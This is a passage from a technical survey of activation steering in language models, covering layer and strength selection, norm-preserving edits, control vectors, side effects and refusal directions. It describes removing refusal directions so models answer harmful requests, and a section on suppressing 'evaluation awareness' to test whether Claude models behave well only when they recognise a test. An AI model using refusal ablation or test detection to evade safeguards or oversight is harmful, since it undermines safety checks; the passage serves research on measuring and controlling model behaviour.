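A direction can score high without changing the model's behaviour. This sometimes happens with directions from the last prompt token, because they strongly affect the activations that immediately follow. Siu and colleagues therefore discard last-token candidates from layers beyond the point where the other tokens' scores typically peak. They also discard candidates with a KL divergence above 0.1, so the complete procedure uses next-token probabilities but no written replies.

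COSMIC and Arditi and colleagues' rule both found a direction in seven models, and the layers they selected were never more than one apart. COSMIC also works when scoring replies can't, such as when an instruction makes the models refuse every validation prompt. In 10 of 12 tests with such an instruction, it selected the same layer and token as it had without one.

The behavioural rule has the advantage that it can reject every candidate, as it did for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. For the same model, COSMIC selected a direction from layer 0 that had almost no effect.

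### Making strengths comparable

A coefficient of 5 can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Each layer normalises its input to a standard length before using it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the activation. Raj therefore reports a relative strength,

$$\eta = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{\text{average } \|a\|}$$

which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

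Suppose the steering vector has length 4 at two layers, and the average activation has length 20 at the earlier layer and 200 at the later one. A coefficient of 2.5 adds a vector of length 10 at both layers, so the relative strength is $10/20 = 0.5$ at the earlier layer and $10/200 = 0.05$ at the later one. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees at the earlier layer and 3 degrees at the later one. A relative strength of 0.2 at both layers would require coefficients of 1 and 10, respectively.

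The suitable strength varies between models as well as between layers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers sycophancy, tried coefficients up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are shorter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the added vector to the length of each activation, so the relative change is the same for every token.

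### What happens when the strength is too high

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens in the extreme case. As the coefficient grows, the added vector outweighs everything that came from the prompt. The final normalisation then removes its length, and the scores for the next token approach

$$W\,\text{norm}(v)$$

where $W$ contains the output weights. The prompt no longer appears in this expression, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the user wrote. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In other cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the output was no longer meaningful.

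Before that point, the probability of most words related to the concept rises, peaks and then falls as a few tokens come to dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that, in a simplified, perfectly trained model, steering with a strength $\alpha$ near zero raises the prediction loss in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Such a model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small step in any direction raises it very little, but doubling the step roughly quadruples the increase. In real language models, they also observed a loss curve that is U-shaped around zero and levels off at high strengths.

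They recommend first finding the largest coefficient at which the output still depends on the prompt, then searching below it for the coefficient that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a limit. This limit also helps keep the measurement accurate, because an automatic judge may score gibberish as hallucination. Hundia and colleagues accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 replies were reasonably fluent. Even when replies are fluent, the effect may not grow steadily with the coefficient. In one Gemma model from which Siu and colleagues had removed refusal, adding the refusal vector at two or three times its normal strength increased compliance with harmful requests.

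### Keeping the activation's length fixed

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Norm-preserving methods change only the direction. The simplest adds the vector and rescales the result to the original length:

$$a' = \|a\|\,\frac{a + \alpha v}{\|a + \alpha v\|}$$

Another fixes the final cosine similarity with the concept, $\gamma$, for every token. If $u$ is the concept's unit direction and $w$ is the unit vector along the part of $a$ perpendicular to it, then

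$$a' = \|a\|\left(\gamma u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,w\right)$$

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared such methods on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only an activation's direction were about as accurate as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length were close to chance. This supports the idea that the direction encodes the concept.

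Keeping the activation's length fixed still caused problems at high strengths. If the activation starts out perpendicular to the concept, the formula at $\gamma = 0.7$ shrinks its perpendicular part to $\sqrt{1 - 0.49} = 71\%$ of the original length. Plain addition can reach the same angle without shrinking that part, but it makes the activation 1.4 times as long. Aparin and Gaintseva tried an intermediate version that multiplies the final length by 1.2. Compared with a fixed length, this lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

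They suggest that the extra length leaves more room for other information. Another possibility is that it protects the edit and the remaining information from what later layers add. Those layers normalise their inputs, so lengthening the activation barely changes what they compute, but it makes their contributions smaller relative to the activation.

### The cost of choosing the best of hundreds

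Selecting the candidate with the largest measured effect overestimates that effect, because the top measurement usually reflects favorable random error as well as a real effect. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare many treatments, calls this the winner's curse.

Suppose 110 candidates have no effect, and each scores 50% on average on a test of 50 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 110 would average about 68%, an apparent gain of 18 points. Real candidates are tested on the same questions, and neighbouring layers behave alike, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is normally smaller. It can still matter. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites work showing that overfitting during model selection can be as large as the differences between the algorithms being compared.

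Small validation sets make the choice of layer and strength less reliable. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) chose a layer and coefficient from replies to five questions, then refined the coefficient in steps of 0.1. Five replies are probably too few to show whether a coefficient of 2.3, for example, works better than 2.4.

The remedy is to measure the chosen setting again on fresh prompts. When Raj did this with all settings frozen, the probability of the target behaviour rose by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.125 on the validation set, so selection had hardly inflated the gain. However, some settings no longer met their limits on side effects. Of the 24 nonzero settings chosen under the 1-point limit, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 met the limit again. Under the 3-point limit, 44 of 55 met it again. Raj notes that the 1-point result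 may partly reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

Because candidates are selected by behaviour, the final direction may not be the one that separates the prompt sets most. Each candidate has the widest gap between the means at its own layer and token, but the one selected is the candidate that best changed the model's behaviour within the permitted side effects. Siu and colleagues found that at many of their selected layers, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts pointed in almost the same direction.

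## How is a direction tested as a cause of behaviour?

Researchers test whether a direction causes a behaviour either by adding it to the model's activations or by removing it from them. The two interventions test different claims.

### Adding and removing a toxicity direction

As a reminder, activation addition and projection removal change an activation $a$ along a unit direction $u$ as follows:

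$$a_{\text{add}} = a + \alpha u, \qquad a_{\text{remove}} = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose $u = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ represents toxicity. A harmless comment has the activation $(0.5, 1, 2)$ and a toxic one has $(3, 1, 2)$, so their projections on $u$ are 1 and 3.

Adding $2u$ to the harmless comment's activation gives $(2.1, 2.2, 2)$ and raises its projection to 3, the same as the toxic comment's. Subtracting $3u$ from the toxic comment's activation gives $(0.6, -0.8, 2)$ and reduces its projection to 0.

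If we add $2u$ to both activations, the projections become 3 and 5. They still differ by 2 because addition shifts every activation equally. If we instead remove the projection from every activation, all the projections become 0, so texts no longer differ along that direction.

A projection of zero isn't always neutral. Here it is lower than the harmless comment's projection, so removal could push the model into an unusual state. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark from the group behind COSMIC, include a method that instead resets the projection to $m^-$, the average for the negative set:

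$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u + m^- u$$

With $m^- = 1$, the toxic comment's activation becomes $(1.4, -0.2, 2)$, and its projection is 1.

Later layers can also write the removed component back into the residual stream. Researchers often add a vector at a single layer but remove a direction at every layer. One of the benchmark's methods removes it from each layer's input and from everything the layers write.

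### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. If a model answers civil prompts with insults after researchers add the toxicity direction, the direction is sufficient for those prompts at that layer and strength. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. If the model still answers provocative prompts with insults after the removal, the direction wasn't necessary.

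Adding a direction can change a model's behaviour even when removing it does not, and the reverse can also be true. Suppose a model has two routes from "sister" to "nurse", and only one uses the gender direction. Adding the direction to a sentence about a neighbour would make "nurse" more likely, but removing it from a sentence about a sister might change little, because the other route would still work. The opposite can happen when a behaviour needs two conditions at once. If a model writes insults only when it represents both hostility and permission to be rude, removing either would stop the insults, but adding hostility alone would not produce them.

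Subtracting a vector does not replace the removal test. Subtracting $3u$ from the harmless comment's activation gives a projection of $-2$, far below the harmless level. This strong push in the opposite direction could change the model's behaviour even if the model never normally uses $u$.

### The steps of a full test

A full test has several steps, and each can expose a different false positive.

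1. Add and subtract the vector. The behaviour should increase in one case and decrease in the other.
2. Try several strengths and plot the behaviour against them, which gives a dose-response curve.
3. Repeat the test with control vectors that should not carry the concept.
4. Fix the direction, layer and strength, then measure the effect on held-out prompts.
5. Score written replies as well as answer probabilities.
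6. Measure the model's other abilities, such as mathematics.
7. Measure other behaviours that the vector might change.

Ong and colleagues summarised each dose-response curve by its slope. For every prompt, they generated four replies at each of five strengths and fitted a straight line to the scores $s$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\,s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

Suppose the average scores at coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6. The slope is $2.7/10 = 0.27$ points per unit, or about 1.1 points over the whole range. Scores of 2.5, 2.2, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 would give a slope of zero, although steering in either direction increases the behaviour. Looking at the curve itself is therefore worthwhile, even though Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line.

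Even a random vector can change the score used to measure steering. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events. At the two strengths where steering worked in both directions, a random vector also lowered the social score, by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. At the lower of those strengths, adding the real vector raised the score by 17.1 points compared with the unsteered model, and subtracting it lowered the score by 24.4. Compared with the random vector, the real one scored 23.7 points higher when added and 17.8 points lower when subtracted. The random vector's effect therefore accounts for much of the apparent asymmetry between adding and subtracting, though the researchers tried only one random vector.

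### Freezing the settings before the final test

Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?*, from November 2026, includes nearly all of these steps. It covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues studied. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 questions to compute the vector, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test. The score was the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour, counting only the two options offered.

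Raj used the rule described in the previous section to choose a layer and then a coefficient for each of the two steering directions, at loss budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the benchmarks. This gave 168 choices. Sometimes the best coefficient was zero, and sometimes several budgets led to the same setting, which left 109 distinct nonzero settings. Raj fixed these settings before the final test so that its results could not affect the choice.

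The average held-out gain of 0.124 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.105 to 0.144. Settings that worked well on the validation questions usually worked well on the held-out questions too, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

A setting passed the final test if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour lay entirely on the intended side of zero and the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on each of the three benchmarks.

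| Loss budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Passed both tests | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The last column shows how restrictive the 1-point budget was. Relaxing the budget from 3 to 5 points added only three successes.

The models' ranking also depended on the budget. The Mistral model ranked first at 1 point, where 4 of its 5 nonzero settings passed, but last at 3 points, where 8 of 14 passed. The Qwen model ranked first at 3 points, with 12 of 14 passing.

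Steering that passed these tests still affected the rest of the model. Besides the drop in mathematics accuracy described earlier, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6% under the 3-point budget, and stronger steering generally caused a larger rise.

### What each control rules out

Raj compared every frozen setting with three kinds of control vector, using 20 random draws of each.

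| Vector | What matches the real vector | Average gain | Settings where the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vector | – | 0.124 | – |
| Norm-matched random | Length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled | Length, texts and method | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, matched on off-target KL | Effect on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest result, so the last column shows how often the real vector beat nearly all of its controls.

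The near-zero averages show that disturbing the model did not by itself increase the behaviour, but individual control vectors may still have had effects. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so effects that reverse with the vector's sign cancel out in the average. The last column therefore matters more.

Testing a random direction with the same norm rules out that any vector of that length would have changed the behaviour. But vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Shafran and Geva found that the output responds mostly to about 1% of the dimensions, so a typical random vector may have little effect because little of its length lies in those dimensions.

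Matching the off-target KL divergence deals with this problem. For each random direction, Raj adjusted the coefficient until next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about other behaviours changed as much as they did with the real vector, to within 10%. This was possible for 94.7% of the directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation behind this kind of matching:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

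Here $c$ is the coefficient, and the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activation. KL grows with the square of the coefficient. If the real vector produces a KL of 0.10 and a random one produces 0.025, doubling the random vector's coefficient should make the two KL values equal. If the real vector still changes the behaviour more, general disruption can't explain the difference.

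The label-shuffled control tests whether any vector computed from these prompts would have worked. The researcher keeps the pairs but swaps the positive and negative labels in each with probability one half, then computes the average difference as usual. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of these controls at only 53% of the settings.

Luo and colleagues found one reason why shuffled vectors can be so hard to beat. They studied a vector against sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with all directions matched on KL. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. If every pair's difference contains some of the same component, random signs rarely cancel it completely. The typical size of the remaining cosine is roughly

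$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of }(d_i \cdot u)^2}{\text{average of }\|d_i\|^2}}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ is the real direction. More pairs don't reduce this value, because random signs shrink the shared component and everything else in the average at the same rate. In the Qwen model, the formula predicted 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58.

Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The real vector therefore narrowly failed the test Luo and colleagues had set in advance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. This failure is weak evidence against the direction, since the vectors with larger effects were so similar to it. Researchers who use this control should also report the cosines between the shuffled vectors and the real one.

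None of the 320 ordinary random directions matched the real vector's effect, but their average effect was 26.5% as large, so disturbing the model at random did make it less sycophantic in this case. The direction also didn't have to be exact, since vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that a vector is the only one, or even nearly the only one, that works. Reversing the real vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, which is good evidence that its sign matters. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer.

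A vector for a rival concept is a stricter control than a random vector. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) computed two vectors from instructions that differed only in the ethical theory they named, compared their effects on the score for one of the theories, and found the vectors interchangeable. A vector that beats random controls may therefore represent something broader than its label, such as moral reasoning in general.

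Part of this comparison doesn't need a judge, because replies that are identical under both vectors must get identical scores. If a fraction $\pi$ of the replies are identical and scores range from 0 to 1, the average absolute difference in score is at most $1 - \pi$. For example, if 70% of the replies are identical, the difference can't exceed 0.3.

### Written replies

A vector that changes the probability of an answer letter may not have the same effect on written replies. Raj tested three behaviours with 24 open questions each, under the 3-point budget. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 4, with no indication of which ones came from a steered model.

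| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Adding the refusal vector didn't increase refusal. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both increased hallucination, which looks more like disruption of the model than control of the behaviour. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

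In its replies, the Llama 3.1 model also sometimes kept writing until it reached a limit of 4,096 tokens, a fault that can't be seen with multiple-choice questions. This happened on 7 of the 24 refusal questions when Raj subtracted the refusal vector, and on 5 of the 24 hallucination questions when Raj added the hallucination vector.

It also helps to include prompts on which the behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts about 64 facts, with the user mistaken in one prompt and correct in the other. A vector against sycophancy should help the model correct the mistaken user without making it contradict the correct one. They tested a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, using two probability-based scores for each. All four scores improved when the user was mistaken, but three fell when the user was correct. A vector that simply made the model disagree with users would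 produce the same pattern.

Judged by probabilities alone, the Qwen model would have seemed the success, because it produced the only score that held up in both cases. In written replies, however, human raters found almost no improvement in that model, while the DeepSeek model stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was mistaken and did no worse when the user was correct.

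### Effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour usually changes others. In Ong and colleagues' study of 67 behaviours, a direction had 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects on average, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Directions that made the models take more initiative or explain more also made them less concise, and directions for concise replies made them take less initiative and explain less. Differences in reply length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than length.

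The side effects between two traits often differed depending on which trait was steered. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict this asymmetry. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best modified version explained 23%. A direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with its effect on refusal, so a low value doesn't guarantee that steering will leave refusal intact.

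Raj found a similarly weak relationship across 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the effect on another behaviour was 0.29, and it fell to 0.04 when Raj compared only their absolute values.

Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating what happens to a vector in the layers after the edit. From unsteered text, they learned a linear map $W$ from the steered layer to a later one and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The predicted effect of a vector $v_i$ is

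$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Among the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. These predictions could help researchers decide which behaviours to measure, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the measurements.

SteeringSafety, first released in 2025 as *SteeringControl*, measures side effects on established safety benchmarks. It applies five steering methods to three models and covers 18 datasets. Effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising accuracy from 80% to 84% counts as 20%. The measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

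$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that the vector was not meant to affect. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. A rise of 10 points on one dataset and a fall of 10 on another give an entanglement of 10 points.

Steering against bias never achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement, and even that was measured by answer accuracy, which can change for reasons other than bias. The same steering still changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two of the models. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in a Gemma model and to the right in a Llama model. Siu and colleagues had limited the KL divergence on ordinary prompts to 0.1. Without this limit, steering refusal and hallucination became more effective, but the side effects often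 more than doubled.

Side effects were largest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement, while scores on reasoning questions changed by less than 2%. A researcher who checked only those reasoning questions could have concluded that steering was harmless. Raj's mathematics results show that steering can harm reasoning too, perhaps because those problems required the model to write out a solution.

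### Removing evaluation awareness from Claude

Anthropic has used these interventions to check its own safety tests. A model may behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They can test for this effect by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment. The researchers suppressed these representations and measured the effects in scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave and in longer simulated conversations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that some of the vectors came from contrastive statements that the following scenario was fictional or real, and others came from sparse-autoencoder features. During suppression, the model said less often that it was being tested. *Avoiding steering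 awareness by optimizing steering* quotes a passage showing that Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6.

Steering tests need controls. According to gentic.news, when a team repeated the Opus experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5, vectors from unrelated contrasts changed its behaviour as much as the evaluation vectors did. If so, worse behaviour after steering would not show that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

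A model might also detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best of them detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not in its training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. This shows that detection is possible, but ordinary models have not had this training, so it doesn't show that detection affects the usual experiments.

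Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses another technique, a network that translates activations into written descriptions. These descriptions sometimes indicated that the model regarded a conversation as a test without saying so. But the network reads the activations without changing them, so its descriptions can't show whether that belief affected the model's behaviour.

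Researchers can check the steering method on a model whose correct behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, presented in 2026, trained a model to include type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in normal use. Adding a steering vector during evaluation made the model act as it did in normal use.

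## What has the method shown about refusal?

The best-known result from contrastive prompt sets concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful instructions from four safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with another 32 of each for validation. They ran these through 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They then computed the differences in means at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, and used the selection rule described earlier to pick one vector per model.

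Adding that vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests in a test of 100 Alpaca instructions, which they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, a Gemma model with the vector added replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests far less often. The models came from five families and had learned to refuse through two kinds of safety training, so the result isn't specific to one developer's methods.

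The score was crude because any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" counted as a refusal. The yoga reply also raises a question about what the vector represents, because the model justified its refusal by saying that yoga is harmful.

### Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions in such a set and answers nearly all the harmless ones. The two sets therefore differ in harmfulness and in refusal at once. Let $h$ be $+1$ for a harmful request and $-1$ for a harmless one, and let $r$ be $+1$ if the model refuses and $-1$ if it answers. If the activation is

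$$a = b + hH + rR$$

then the difference in means is $2H + 2R$, and more data of the same kind can't separate $H$ from $R$. That takes mismatched cases, in which the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful and harmless requests, with both refused and accepted examples of each. They used the refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless ones as two reference clusters, then checked which cluster the accepted harmful requests and the refused harmless ones were closer to. The result depended on where they read the activation.

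| Where they read the activation | Accepted harmful requests were closer to | Refused harmless requests were closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction, where the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. They took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt, after the template tokens, where the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

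They also raise an objection to this evidence. A model might refuse a harmless request because it has misclassified the request as harmful. The activations at the end of the prompt would then still group by the model's estimate of harmfulness, even though that estimate is wrong for this request.

Steering is a better test, but counting refusals is not enough, because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions are far apart in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. To distinguish their effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No" both without steering and with the refusal direction added, but "Certainly"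 with the harmfulness direction added.

The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request. A vector that only made the model decline would have favoured "No". The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the classification, because if this direction promotes negative words in general, it could have hidden a change in the model's judgement. When the request was harmful, adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", which looks more like a push towards negative words than a judgement that the request was safe. In the comments on an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

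The choice of token is also a confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the projections onto a harmfulness direction read at that position. Some of the grouping in the table could have a similar cause. The steering result is more convincing than the grouping, because a difference in punctuation would hardly explain why steering made a model call a cake request harmful.

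Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness clusters. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 therefore often represented a request as harmful even when it went on to answer it. *HARC* (2026) finds both the harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families and fine-tunes models to link them, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. This made the models more robust without making them refuse more harmless requests.

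### One direction or many?

Researchers also disagree about how many directions can produce refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference in means. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until it controlled refusal, while penalising changes to the model's replies to harmless requests. When they added vectors of equal length, the optimised one induced refusal more effectively than the difference in means.

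They then looked for a whole region of such directions, which they call a concept cone:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

Here the $b_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The weights can't be negative, because going backwards along a refusal direction should weaken refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for distinct directions. An activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

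Many directions can produce refusal even if the model uses only one refusal score, so a cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose later layers compute a single score, $\beta \cdot a$, with $\beta = (0.71, 0.71)$. A step of length 1 along $(1, 0)$ raises the score by 0.71, and so does a step along $(0, 1)$, although the two directions are perpendicular. With five perpendicular directions that had equal effects, a step along each would raise the score by $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

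Wollschläger and colleagues have stronger evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms. They first found that two refusal directions can be perpendicular without being independent, since removing one reduced the activations' cosine similarity with the other in later layers. So they set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They added this requirement to the optimisation and found several directions that each affected refusal more than a random vector did, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In a small Gemma model, the effects also accumulated when they intervened on several directions together, which a single shared mechanism would not easily explain.

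All these searches aimed at the same refusing and complying replies, which the researchers had generated using the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

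| Reason for refusing | Kinds of request | What the steered model's refusals emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General safety (two datasets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice | Danger, illegality, moral objections or professional disclaimers |
| Limits of the model | Tasks it can't do, requests that treat it as human | Impossibility, or not being human |
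| Missing information | Incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer | Confusion, or impossibility |
| No good reason | Harmless requests that look harmful | Danger or illegality |

Each direction came from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. For every kind except the last, the harmless prompts came from the same pool, so differences between those directions had to come from the refusal prompts.

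In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or the model's limits. These values are approximate because sampling noise from the small prompt sets lowers the similarities, while subtracting the average of a shared pool of harmless prompts raises them.

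Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when used for steering. Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering with the 11 directions made the Gemma model refuse 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Any two vectors that make a model refuse almost everything will look alike, so the results at lower steering strengths are more informative. At those strengths, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts also rose together, so steering made the models refuse more often without making them more selective.

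The directions did not all have similar effects. In the Qwen model, most of them pushed refusal rates above 90% for both harmful and harmless prompts, but the direction for incomplete requests left the rates almost unchanged, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

### How both findings can hold

Directions can differ in geometry and still act as a single control if they share a component. Suppose the direction for refusals of kind $k$ is

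$$r_k = c + s_k$$

where $c$ is common to all kinds and $s_k$ is specific to one. If the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to $c$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two directions is

$$\rho = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2}$$

and the cosine similarity between each direction and $c$ is $\sqrt{\rho}$. When $\rho = 0.5$, the two directions are 60 degrees apart, yet a step along either one moves the activation 71% as far along $c$ as a step along $c$ itself. If $c$ determines whether the model refuses and $s_k$ affects the wording, a slightly higher strength makes up for the difference. The directions will then produce similar refusal rates in different styles.

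Joad and colleagues found evidence for a common core of this kind with sparse autoencoders. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active for refused harmful prompts than for accepted harmless ones. A small group of features ranked highly across kinds of refusal, while many others, such as those for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Steering with the average of the top ten features for a kind of refusal produced the same trade-off. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

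The common core $c$ doesn't fully explain the results. If two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.05, the formula gives each a similarity of 0.22 with $c$, so they would need far more strength than the others to have the same effect through $c$ alone. Removing the safety direction also left some non-safety refusals in place, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

One well-chosen vector is enough to make these models refuse, so the "single direction" claim is right about control. It is wrong if it means that the models have only one representation of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests had nearly the same direction across tasks, but mistaken refusals of harmless requests lay among the accepted requests for the same task. A single vector is therefore unlikely to correct those mistakes without affecting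 other replies.

### Refusal across languages

Translation changes almost every token in a prompt while keeping most of its meaning, so it tests whether a direction depends on particular words. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed a refusal direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, after dropping harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer.

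Refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Adding a vector derived from English, German or Thai prompts reduced compliance with harmful requests to near zero in most languages, in all three models tested. Yoruba was the main exception. The Gemma model answered 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba without steering and 28% with the English vector.

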